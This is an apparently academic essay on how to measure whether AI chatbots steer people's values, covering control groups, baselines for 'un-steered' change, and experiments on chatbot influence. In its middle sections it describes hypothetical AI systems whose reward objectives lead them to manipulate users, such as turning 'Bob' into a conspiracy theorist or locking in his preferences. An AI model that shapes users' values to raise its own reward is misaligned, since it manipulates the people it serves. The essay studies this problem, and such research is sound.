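In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a more realistic setting, a citizens' jury, in which a small group of the public hears evidence on a policy question and then discusses it. The jurors, who were considering an Australian environmental issue, changed their attitudes more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute much of this to "deliberation within", meaning that jurors argued the matter through in their own heads. But the jurors were also receiving new information then, so we can't tell from this result how far reflection alone would have moved them.

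Landemore and Mercier's *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within* lists this finding among the challenges to democratic deliberation, since it implies that discussion changes fewer minds than its supporters suppose. Niemeyer's later work *How Deliberation Happens* endorses the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups. That view is compatible with the finding, because private reflection could change attitudes a great deal without improving them. How much it changes attitudes is a separate question from whether it deserves any authority.

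### The effect of being asked, and in what order

A questionnaire can change the attitudes it measures. Downing and colleagues asked participants for their attitudes on several political issues, some more often than others. Brauer (1995) reports that the more often people gave their view on an issue, the more extreme it became. Asking Ana about strangers before, during and after her conversation might therefore produce part of the shift that the researcher is trying to measure.

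This experiment concerned attitudes, and a values questionnaire might have less effect. Asking only twice may also do little harm. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, when participants changed a rating but stayed on the same side of the scale, 45 percent of the changes were towards the extreme, close to the half expected by chance. Researchers can check whether the first questionnaire affects later answers by giving it to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' final answers.

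Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* that changing the order of hypothetical cases also altered people's verdicts on them, about as much for professional philosophers as for two comparison groups. They then looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. In a second experiment, described in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields judged two cases. In one, flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto one. In the other, someone stops the boxcar by pushing or dropping a person into its path.

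On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), participants who saw the switch case first rated flipping the switch at 3.2 on average, while those who had already judged the other case rated it at 4.2. The order alone moved the average verdict from slightly good to slightly bad (d = 0.62). The effect was about the same for philosophers as for other participants. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent rated the two cases as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 56 percent did when it came second.

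Half of the participants were told to consider arguments for and against each act, and to think about how they would respond to variants of the case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and they took about twice as long as the others. The order in which the cases appeared affected their answers at least as much as it affected the others'. But reflection did change their verdicts, as 39 percent of them rated the two cases alike, compared with 54 percent of the others.

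General principles may be less sensitive to order than verdicts on cases. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers supported the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 percent did after the other. The later experiment did not reproduce this difference, with support at 59 percent when the switch case came first and 62 percent when it came second. But it differed from the 2012 study in several ways, and only 66 of its philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, which is too few to settle the matter. Neither experiment included a values questionnaire.

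If Ana had thought alone with her notebook, the first thing to come to mind might have been her brother or a news report about a famine, and her conclusion could have depended on which. So even when the baseline is fixed as an evening of unassisted reflection, V(b) is better understood as a probability distribution than as a single number. An AI that always opened with the same consideration could narrow that distribution or shift it toward one end.

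### Why extreme answers become milder

Researchers may choose participants for their strong views, which leave plenty of room to move in the other direction. On average, such people will give milder answers the next time even if nothing has influenced them, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose 500 people rate the importance of distant strangers' welfare from 1 to 6. A hundred of them always answer 6. The other 400 have a lasting view of 5, but on any given day a quarter of them answer 6 and a quarter answer 4 because of their mood. On Monday, 200 people answer 6, including 100 who always do and 100 who happen to be in a generous mood. The researchers invite these 200 back on Friday. Those who always answer 6 do so again, while the others average 5. The group's average has fallen from 6 to 5.5, although nobody's lasting view has changed.

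The retest correlation determines how large this effect is. If answers are equally spread out on both occasions and the relation between them is a straight line, then

expected second answer = average + r × (first answer − average).

With r = 0.66, as for the moral dilemmas, people who start 2 points above the average will on average be 1.32 points above it a week later, a fall of about 0.7 points even if nothing has influenced them. People who start 2 points below the average will rise by the same amount. Teng and colleagues had to rule out this drift in their chatbot experiment.

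The selection need not be deliberate. Ana may have opened the chatbot on an evening when a documentary had left her feeling unusually guilty. Her concern for strangers would probably have faded by the following week even without the chatbot, but a follow-up questionnaire might make it look as if the chatbot had reduced it.

Regression to the mean and the mere thought effect can also offset each other. Among people with extreme views, regression to the mean makes answers milder, while the mere thought effect makes them more extreme. If such a group thinks alone for an hour and its average doesn't move, the two effects may have canceled out.

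### Telling an AI's effect from ordinary movement

A control group can account for much of this, but only if its members spend a comparable time considering the question without the AI and answer the same questionnaires in the same order. They should come from the same pool as the AI group, with the same selection for strong views, if any, so that both groups regress to the mean equally. Their answers will usually change too, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' control group, and researchers can subtract that change from the AI group's.

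Researchers also need more than two measurements, because with only two they can't tell a lasting change from a passing mood. Several measurements before the conversation would show how much each person's answers normally vary and whether they were already shifting in one direction, and several afterward would show whether the change lasts. Boerstler and colleagues also recommend repeating difficult questions at different times when the decision is important. Since repeating questions may make attitudes more extreme, the control group has to answer them just as often.

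The normal variation puts the size of an effect in perspective. In the invented experiment with two groups of 100, the standard deviation was 0.8 and the AI's estimated effect was 0.4 points. If the retest correlation for that rating is 0.66, the change in one person's answer between two occasions has a standard deviation of

0.8 × √(2 × (1 − 0.66)) ≈ 0.66

without any influence. Across 100 people, these random changes largely average out. The uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' changes is only about 0.09 points, so an effect of 0.4 stands out clearly. For Ana alone, a rise of 0.4 would be well within her ordinary variation. Averaging three questionnaires before the conversation and three after it would reduce that variation from 0.66 to about 0.38 if her moods on the different days were independent, which is still about as large as the effect.

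## Which course of change counts as un-steered

A control group shows how people's values change under one condition, which researchers have to choose. If Ana discusses a question with an AI, they could compare her values afterward with her values that morning, with what they would have been if she had watched a film instead, or with what they would have been if she had thought the question through alone. Each comparison has a reason in its favor, but each gives odd results in some cases.

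### Candidate baselines

The simplest baseline is the person's starting values. Ana reported hers before the chatbot could affect them, so nobody has to estimate them. But values change over the years even without AI, and comparing against starting values attributes that change to the AI too. Starting values are also a poor training target. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would soon have questioned them himself.

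Using the passage of time as the baseline avoids this. It compares Ana's values with what she would have valued on the same date without the AI, which is the natural evolution in Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence. The baseline includes the effects of growing older, the news and conversations with friends, so the comparison shows what difference the AI made. However, a person's values could have become worse without the AI. If a chatbot talks a lonely teenager out of the extremist group he is drifting into, it has caused a large shift in his values relative to this baseline. The baseline also gets harder to specify as more people use AI, since Ana's friends may repeat to her what their own chatbots told them.

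Without the chatbot, Ana might not have thought about strangers at all that evening. Using unassisted reflection as the baseline separates the chatbot's effect from the effect of thinking. It also fits the common idea that people's values are their own if they reached them by thinking for themselves. But because of the mere thought effect, a man who mildly resents his neighbors might end up hating them after an evening of brooding. A chatbot that left his resentment unchanged would then count as having shifted him towards tolerance.

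Another option is to expose people to similar material without the AI's selection, for example by giving them random recommendations. This holds the amount of reading and thinking constant, so it suits a test for steering better than the other baselines do. But somebody has to choose the pool of items to draw from. If 90 of 100 available articles about foreign aid argue for giving more, a random selection of ten will contain nine such articles on average. Giving equal space to each side is no more neutral on a question such as whether slavery was wrong. Carroll and colleagues give an example of a recommender that can show either news or clickbait. They counted showing news as doing nothing because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

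Philosophers have proposed the more demanding standard of what someone would want after reflecting with full information. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analyzed moral judgments as claims about how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and otherwise normal. Peter Railton applied a similar idea to a single person's good in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk is a poor remedy. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, which for Railton makes them good for him.

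For Ana, this baseline is what a fully informed Ana would want the actual Ana to value. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a similar baseline. This kind of baseline is attractive because it gives people a reason to care about the comparison. If the chatbot moved Ana away from it, the chatbot would have led her into a mistake, whereas moving her away from what she would have thought after watching a film might be harmless.

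Some objections concern whether such a standard has definite content or any authority. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that nobody could hold all the required information at once. To compare a life built around her family with an aid worker's life, Ana would have to know what each is like from the inside, but after living one she may be unable to experience the other as someone who had never lived the first would. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argued that a person changed enough to take in all this information might no longer share Ana's outlook, so it is unclear why Ana should accept that person's verdict.

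David Velleman's objection in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) matters most for measurement. The same facts move people differently depending on whether they meet them as words, pictures or statistics, and "full information" doesn't specify which. A chatbot that gave Ana every relevant fact would still have to choose how to present them, and the baseline was supposed to reveal the influence of such choices. Carroll and colleagues also point out that nobody can reach the ideal observer's state of mind, so researchers can't put people in it and ask them questions.

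Researchers can also compare the AI's users with people who have discussed the question with one another. Other people raise objections that someone thinking alone might miss, but they also put pressure on each other's views.

### Bob and Derek

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues show what can happen when an AI acts on one of these baselines. In the first, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Bob scores each action by his preferences at the time. In his natural state, he gives inaction 10 points and conspiracy theories −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives inaction −100 and conspiracy theories 100.

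The second example adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, the greatest ambition of a man named Derek is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

The baselines mostly give the same result for Bob. He would keep his starting values if he spent some time without the AI, and those values weigh against showing him conspiracy theories. Derek is harder because, if the AI leaves him alone, he goes on wanting to be a poet. If the AI helps him become one, he loses that wish, so the AI can preserve the wish only by leaving it unfulfilled. Full information may not help either, because Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and learning that it would might not change his mind. Even if researchers knew Derek's un-steered values exactly, an AI that acted on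 them could still change them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI. The objectives differ mainly in whose evaluation counts, for example that of Derek as an aspiring poet or as an unhappy one. The table shows the policy that scores highest under each objective when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
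|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage poetry until the last step, then stop |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step under inaction | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
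| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the AI must not alter their natural course | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he has at that step, and the AI plans only one step ahead | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | All the sets he could come to have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

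Real-time reward uses no baseline, and Bob's case shows why a baseline might be useful. Over two steps, inaction earns 10 + 10 = 20 from Bob, while conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, inaction earns 30 and conspiracy theories earn 100, so an AI that plans three or more steps ahead turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues consider this objective the closest match to recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximize clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

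A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob's −100 is too small a penalty, since he would object far more strongly to a lifetime of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own figure to outweigh the new penalty, natural Bob could increase the penalty again, and the escalation would never end.

Under final reward, the AI keeps Derek writing until the last step and then lets him stop. His old ambition returns and makes him approve of all the time he spent as a poet, even though he hated it while it lasted.

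### Lock-in, leftover influence and inaction

An AI that optimizes for a person's starting values can lock those values in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he lost interest by chance, the AI would revive it, because it would still judge his life by his original preferences. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would probably give the same answer.

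The natural shifts objective allows for growth by following the course that the person's preferences would have taken without the AI. It scores each step with every set of preferences the person might have had by then, weighted by how likely each was:

score at step t = Σ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R_θ(step t),

where the sum runs over the possible states of mind θ, and R_θ is the reward function that goes with each. If Ana had a 30 percent chance of coming to weigh strangers equally with her family without the AI, her possible preferences would get weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Those weights stay the same whatever the AI does to her, so it can't raise its score just by making her easier to please.

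But the AI may still change her, because some of the things she would have wanted may change people. Without the AI, Derek would certainly have kept his ambition, so the AI gives that ambition all the weight. The AI then makes him a poet, and his actual preferences move away from the natural course that the AI uses to score itself. Such an AI would also have no reason to help people improve on their natural course. If the lonely teenager would have joined the extremists without the chatbot, the chatbot scores its help by an extremist's preferences.

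Constrained real-time reward forbids the leftover influence. The AI may pursue whatever people want at each moment, as long as every possible sequence of their preferences stays exactly as likely as if the AI did nothing. This protects Derek from the poet's life. Taken literally, it also forbids a chatbot from raising Ana's chance from 30 percent to 31, which rules out almost any worthwhile conversation. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only doing nothing satisfies the constraint.

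ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, lets an AI influence people only through policies that are "unambiguously desirable" (the "UD" in the name), meaning that they score at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that no other can outscore by one set of preferences without scoring lower by another. For Bob, this leaves only inaction, because the two versions of him disagree about everything else the AI could do. The case of the tired woman and her AI trainer has the same mathematical form, so the trainer would have to leave her on the couch.

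In another example, ParetoUD does permit influence, with a questionable result. A man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still misses his target. ParetoUD allows this because even the anxious man would rather drink two units than one. Its guarantee covers how each version of the man ranks the AI's policies, and it doesn't prevent the AI from making him less contented.

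These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail with real users. They also show that the difficulty would remain even if researchers solved the measurement problem, because in every example the AI knows exactly what the person would want under each policy.

### Baselines for side effects

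Researchers who want to stop AI agents from causing collateral damage also need a baseline, and they deduct points when an agent's surroundings end up different from it. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), deduct points when the agent can no longer reach situations it could have reached from the baseline, or can reach them only more slowly. Applied to values, this kind of measure would track whether Ana could still return to her old view or move on to another, rather than how far she had moved.

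The choice of baseline creates problems like those with Bob and Derek. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people from making irreversible changes, which resembles lock-in. If the baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, the agent may do its task and then undo the benefit to return the world to that state. A chatbot with this baseline might help Ana reach a view and then talk her out of it.

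Stepwise inaction avoids the second problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can cause harm, as when a driver stops steering on a winding road. If the baseline already includes the crash, the agent isn't penalized for damage the crash would have caused anyway. The equivalent for a chatbot would be falling silent halfway through a conversation with someone in distress. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such alternatives are hard to define without reference to a particular task.

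A stepwise baseline could also miss gradual influence on values. Suppose each of 40 messages moves Ana's rating by 0.05 points. Each comparison starts from where the previous message left her, so it shows a shift of only 0.05 points, even though her rating has moved by 2 points by the end.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restricts how an agent can earn its reward instead of penalizing what it changes. It uses the term "delicate" for parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as users' preferences. In its toy example, a person stands on a short path, and the agent can either take a longer path for a small reward or push the person into the river and take the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still on the path whatever it does,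 so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. If it finds the person already in the river, it takes the short path.

An AI trained on a path-specific objective doesn't score higher by changing people's preferences, but it may still change them as a side effect. The approach therefore depends on these side effects being mild. Carroll and colleagues doubt that they generally are, citing Farquhar and his coauthors' own simulated recommender system, and so count side effects as influence. The objective also doesn't show what Ana would have come to value without the AI.

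### Does unassisted reflection have special authority?

Many people would equate "un-steered" with unassisted reflection, since nobody is choosing arguments for Ana while she sits alone with a notebook. But the ideas she writes down came from somewhere. An argument against giving her solitary conclusions any special authority goes as follows:

1. Something steers a person's values if it selects what she encounters and the direction in which her values change depends on that selection.
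2. When Ana reflects alone, most of the considerations that occur to her come from her upbringing, friends, books and news feeds, which presented some considerations and left out others.
3. If these sources had presented different considerations, she would often have reached a different conclusion.
4. Therefore, these sources steer her unassisted reflection.
5. If outside sources steer two courses of reflection, neither has more authority than the other unless they differ in some further way that matters.
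6. The absence of an AI is not such a difference.
7. Therefore, unassisted reflection has no special authority.

The second premise is hard to deny. News feeds make it stronger, because a recommender system may have been choosing what Ana reads for years before her evening alone. The third premise has some support from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, in which the order of two cases changed philosophers' verdicts. If such a small difference in presentation can matter, a different childhood probably matters more. But the third premise may hold for only some questions. If Ana would reject cruelty after almost any upbringing, her sources didn't steer her to that view in the relevant sense.

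The sixth premise is the most disputable. Ana's parents, teachers and friends pulled her in different directions, and she had years to compare and resist their influences. A single chatbot might push millions of people the same way in an evening. These differences matter, but the presence or absence of an AI doesn't by itself produce them. Someone who grew up in an isolated sect may never have had competing influences, and a chatbot could provide some by bringing up views she had never encountered. So the argument shows that reflection doesn't have authority just because it is unassisted, but it is still compatible with preferring reflection that includes varied influences and time to resist them.

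Measurement is still possible despite that conclusion, because a baseline doesn't have to be an ideal to identify a cause. The control patients in a drug trial may be very ill, but comparing them with the treated patients still shows what the drug did. Similarly, comparing Ana's values with those she would have reached by thinking alone isolates the chatbot's effect, even if an evening alone with a notebook is a poor way to form values.

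This reply lets researchers choose a baseline to suit their question. If a school wants to know what its students' values would be without a chatbot, the right comparison is how those values would change over time without one. If a developer wants to know whether the chatbot's choice of arguments matters, a different selection of arguments is a better comparison. But the reply doesn't help someone who wants an AI to find out what Ana would value and then act on it, because the AI would be using her baseline values to decide what it should do, and that use does require the baseline to have authority.

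### Judging a change by how it happened

Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it came about, without using a baseline. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect these changes. AI systems should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here concerns the process, much as people can consider an election legitimate whatever they think of the winner.

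One plausible test of whether a change is legitimate is how far the person directs it and whether she can slow, stop or reverse it. Ana might suspect that she has a blind spot about strangers and spend months reading and volunteering to find out. Or she might fall in with a group that cuts her off from her family and keeps her short of sleep until she agrees with them. Either process could leave her with the same concern for strangers, but most people would object only to the second. The case would be less clear if her news feed gradually filled with videos about famine. Nobody would be forcing her to watch, but she would not have set out to change her values.

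This test has difficult cases too, such as someone with an addiction who chooses a treatment program precisely because she can't leave it halfway. It also still needs counterfactuals. Finding that an AI prevented a legitimate change requires knowing that the change would otherwise have happened, which brings back the passage of time as a baseline. Whether Ana could have turned back also depends on what would have happened if she had tried.

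In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) propose that a change in a person's values is authentic only if she can, at least in principle, become aware of it. Authenticity matters to them because autonomy requires that people's values be their own. A person who can't become aware of a change can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world, deliberates and acts. An unnoticed shift that conflicts with those commitments is inauthentic, and Buijsman and colleagues fear that many small shifts of this kind could build up over years of using AI.

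Buijsman and colleagues draw on two experiments. In Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified medical images with help from a biased AI, and they still made more errors than others after the AI was removed. In Jakesch and colleagues (2023), participants wrote about social media with an assistant that favored one side, and their own opinions moved towards that side. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30 percent when it contradicted that view. These results make unnoticed influence plausible, but they concern classification errors and an attitude to one issue, and the follow-up in the first experiment was a single task. Buijsman and colleagues present the idea that such effects accumulate into a lasting change of values as a hypothesis, and it is still one.

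Ana would meet the awareness condition because she knows her view has changed. But she may not know that the chatbot's selection of arguments changed it, so she could meet the condition and still have been steered. Researchers also can't find unnoticed shifts by asking people about them, so they still need a baseline.

Aboodi (2025) argues that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them but not in their own right, and that concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) cultures. In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) maintain that shifts that alienate people from their own identity are a problem beyond manipulation, and one that designers of AI systems need to address. They consider it a special concern for people outside WEIRD cultures, because large language models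 tend to reflect American values.

Whether the first criticism succeeds depends on what manipulation requires. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases where an algorithm selects content, no one can identify one. If that is right, someone who objects only to manipulation would have no objection to a system that changes millions of people's values without anyone intending it. Some philosophers hold that carelessness about how one influences others is enough for manipulation. That definition would cover many of the cases that worry Buijsman and colleagues, so the dispute would be largely about which word to use.

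The second criticism may limit who should care about self-rule, but there are other grounds for concern. Someone who thinks children should take their values from their parents could still object if a chatbot replaced those values with American ones without anybody noticing, because they want to preserve a tradition rather than protect self-rule.

Some AI alignment researchers doubt whether anyone can separate good counsel from manipulation, even in principle. People's long-term goals are partly unsettled, and even a plain fact can change what someone wants. When people say that someone manipulated Ana, they seem to mean that her action traces back to another person's will instead of her own. But her own will also has causes, including her biology, her circumstances and everything others have told her. People also tend to call an influence inspiration if they like the result and manipulation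 if they don't. A more capable AI would make the distinction harder to draw, because if it could predict how each possible reply would change Ana, it would be choosing what she came to value whenever it chose a reply.

The baselines don't reliably separate counsel from manipulation. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing, a useful fact that changes Ana's mind counts as influence just as a trick does. If the baseline is the view she would reach after unlimited reflection, counsel would move her towards it and manipulation would move her away, but such reflection might have no single endpoint, or might end somewhere she would find insane. Developers could instead build an AI that had no aims about what she ends up wanting, but it would struggle to explain anything difficult, because explaining something well involves trying to make the listener understand it, and understanding often changes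 what people want.

Part of the distinction can be saved, because an AI could aim for Ana to understand the arguments without aiming for her to accept any particular conclusion. Deception can also be defined without a theory of free will, as communicating falsehoods or half-truths that predictably lead another person to act on false beliefs in the deceiver's interest. The hard case is a chatbot that tells Ana only true and relevant things but would have moved her the other way if it had told her different ones. Ana could say before the conversation which methods of persuasion she would object to. The chatbot would have to follow those instructions throughout, since her views about persuasion can shift too.

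## Experiments comparing people with and without an AI

In an experiment on questions like Ana's, researchers would randomly assign her either to discuss strangers and family with a chatbot or to join a control group. Any difference between the groups would then reflect everything that only one of them did. If the control group went home after the first questionnaire, the chatbot's apparent effect would include the effect of an evening's thinking that Ana might have done alone. Researchers could avoid this by having the control group spend the evening writing about the same questions in notebooks.

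### What each control group isolates

| What the control group does | What both groups have in common | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Only answers the questionnaires | The news, growing older, repeated questions | Thinking about the topic, new information, the conversation |
| Thinks, writes or speaks about the topic unaided | The above, plus thinking about the topic | New information, the conversation, the AI's choice of what to raise |
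| Chats with the AI about something else | Using a chatbot | Thinking about the topic, new information, the AI's choice of what to raise |
| Reads a fixed text about the topic | Thinking about the topic, the contents of the text | The exchange of messages, anything the AI adds to the text |
| Searches the web | Looking up information on the topic | Differences between what the AI presents and what people find themselves |
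| Talks to a person | A conversation about the topic | Differences between the AI and that person |
| Uses an AI that favors the opposite view | Everything except the direction the AI favors | The direction the AI favors |

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used a control group with no task. Its 1,400 American participants either had 12 conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, about personal topics they had picked, or only filled in the surveys at the start and end. If the chatbot users changed more, thinking about their personal lives 12 times might have caused it even without the AI. The study's comparisons between sycophantic, challenging and neutral chatbots avoid this problem because all three groups had the same number of conversations.

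Having the control group chat with the AI about an unrelated topic makes sense when using a chatbot might itself change people's answers. The control group in *DeliberationBench* (2026) talked to the chatbot about travel because half of the study's policy topics were about how chatbots and people interact. When the comparison group reads a fixed text instead, researchers often have an AI write it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some participants discussed a political issue with an AI and others read a single AI-written message.

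Comparisons with a human partner are less common. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants answered 18 moral dilemmas under the influence of other people, of an AI, or of an AI that gave reasoning, while a control group answered without influence. This design can show whether an AI sways participants more than other people do. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared arguing with an AI to arguing without one, and acknowledges that it couldn't separate the effect of having an AI as partner from the effect of having a dialogue at all. It recommends live conversations between two people as a control.

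Even a well-chosen control group doesn't show which part of a conversation caused an effect. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) imagines a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot and will probably have very different conversations with it. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, but not the effect of the incivility each person encountered. Similarly, if people whose chatbots mentioned famine came to care most about strangers, they may have raised the topic themselves because they already cared. To measure the effect of mentioning famine, researchers would have to randomize whether the chatbot mentions it.

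### Three chatbots that gave no advice

Rahman and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Ana's conversation. They measured values with Schwartz's questionnaire and told the chatbots not to recommend anything. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, 50 to each. The session took about half an hour and had three phases. In each, participants read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 of the questionnaire's 57 items.

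All three dilemmas set a person's own interests against obligations to others. The first was the job offer in another city. In the second, an 18-year-old wants to use a sports scholarship and become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In the third, a 23-year-old who provides most of a disabled sibling's care has just signed a tenancy agreement two hours away. Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the dilemmas and of the questionnaire items so that neither order could explain a difference between the groups.

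The groups' tasks differed only in the second phase. Before writing their advice, the AI users discussed the dilemma with their chatbot until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing. The chatbots were instructed to help people reason without advocating any value or settling the dilemma. The control group instead read an AI-written text of about 350 words that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

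The main outcome was personal focus, which weights each group of values by its number of items:

personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10.

A score of zero means that someone gives personal and social values equal weight. Rahman and colleagues then compared how far each group had moved since the first phase:

effect = (AI group's later mean − AI group's first mean) − (control group's later mean − control group's first mean).

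Researchers call this a difference in differences. It estimates the average induced shift, S(b), where the baseline b is reading the fixed text.

Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen relative to the control group by 0.43 points among ChatGPT users, 0.38 among Claude users and 0.31 among Gemini users (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Most of the rise came from self-enhancement, meaning that participants gave more weight to personal success. Their centered scores for self-transcendence fell, but mainly because they rated the items in general more highly. Their uncentered ratings for concern about others hardly changed.

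One task later, the gap between each AI group and the control group was close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.08. For Gemini users, the gap closed because their scores fell by about 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11. Nearly a third of the narrowing therefore came from the control group, which had been drifting towards personal focus throughout the session. Measured against their own starting values, however, the three AI groups kept about 60 percent of their average movement around Schwartz's circle.

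The p-values for the gaps after the conversation imply a margin of error of roughly 0.26 points either way. If the margin was similar one task later, the results are compatible with a remaining shift of 0.2 points. So the experiment shows that the effect shrank, but not that it disappeared.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because no group thought the dilemma through without AI. The published figures understate how far the chatbots moved people compared with thinking alone if the fixed text moved its readers towards personal focus, and overstate it if the text moved them towards social focus. The control group also spent less time on the second phase, about 9 minutes compared with 12 to 14 for the AI users, with a median gap of 3.7 minutes. Some or all of the effect could therefore have come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this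 and recommend controls that match the time. To answer Ana's question, the study would have needed a group that spent the same time on the dilemma with a notebook and read nothing written by an AI.

The lack of that group also makes it hard to say why all three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the Western, individualistic slant that earlier work found in commercial language models. But the three chatbots also had the same instructions, opening question and dilemmas, and thinking more about these dilemmas might lead people towards personal focus whatever prompts it. The experiment found an induced shift relative to the fixed text, but it did not show steering, because people's values moved in much the same direction whichever chatbot they used.

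### Whose words ended up in the advice

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether participants borrowed from their chatbots. Two texts about a job offer will both mention salaries even if their writers have never met, so overlap alone proves little. They therefore compared each person's advice with the messages from that person's own chatbot, and then with the messages another participant had received from the same chatbot about the same dilemma. Their measure of overlap was the share of distinct content words in the advice that also appeared in the messages:

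overlap = (distinct content words in both the advice and the messages) / (distinct content words in the advice).

The overlap was five to seven percentage points higher for people's own conversations than for the matched ones, and similarity in meaning was also higher. The longest shared sequence averaged only about one and a half content words, so people weren't copying sentences.

This comparison rules out the dilemma and the choice of chatbot as explanations. It can't show that the ideas began with the AI, because each chatbot was replying to what its user had typed. If Ana writes that she feels guilty about her brother, the chatbot will probably mention guilt in its reply, and she may mention it again later in her text. The word would then count as overlap with her conversation even though she used it first. Researchers could check for this by excluding words that the participant used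 before the chatbot did. The amount of borrowing didn't predict whose values shifted or by how much.

### Trials with unaided reflection

Some newer experiments include the group that Rahman and colleagues lacked. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants read an introduction to a policy and then did one of three things for seven minutes. Some talked to an AI that helped them state their views, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider opposing positions. Others wrote alone about their stance, following instructions for the same mental exercises. The rest watched an unrelated video.

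With these three groups, researchers can separate the effect of reflecting from the effect of the AI. If support for a policy rose by 0.1 points among those who watched the video, 0.4 among those who wrote alone and 0.6 among those who used the AI, reflecting would account for 0.3 points and the AI for a further 0.2. If researchers compared only the AI and video groups, they would attribute all 0.5 points to the AI. Everyone in this study then joined a three-person discussion, so any answers collected afterwards would also reflect the influence of two other people.

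*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tests whether an AI steers people's views and includes a control group without an AI. Participants spoke aloud with an AI that maintained that feminism has gone too far, one that maintained it has not gone far enough, or one with no assigned stance. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views. Comparing the groups that spoke with the two opinionated AIs shows whether the direction of change depends on the AI. Comparing each AI group with the control group shows how much people's views changed relative to only stating them. But recording a short statement may take less time and thought than having a conversation.

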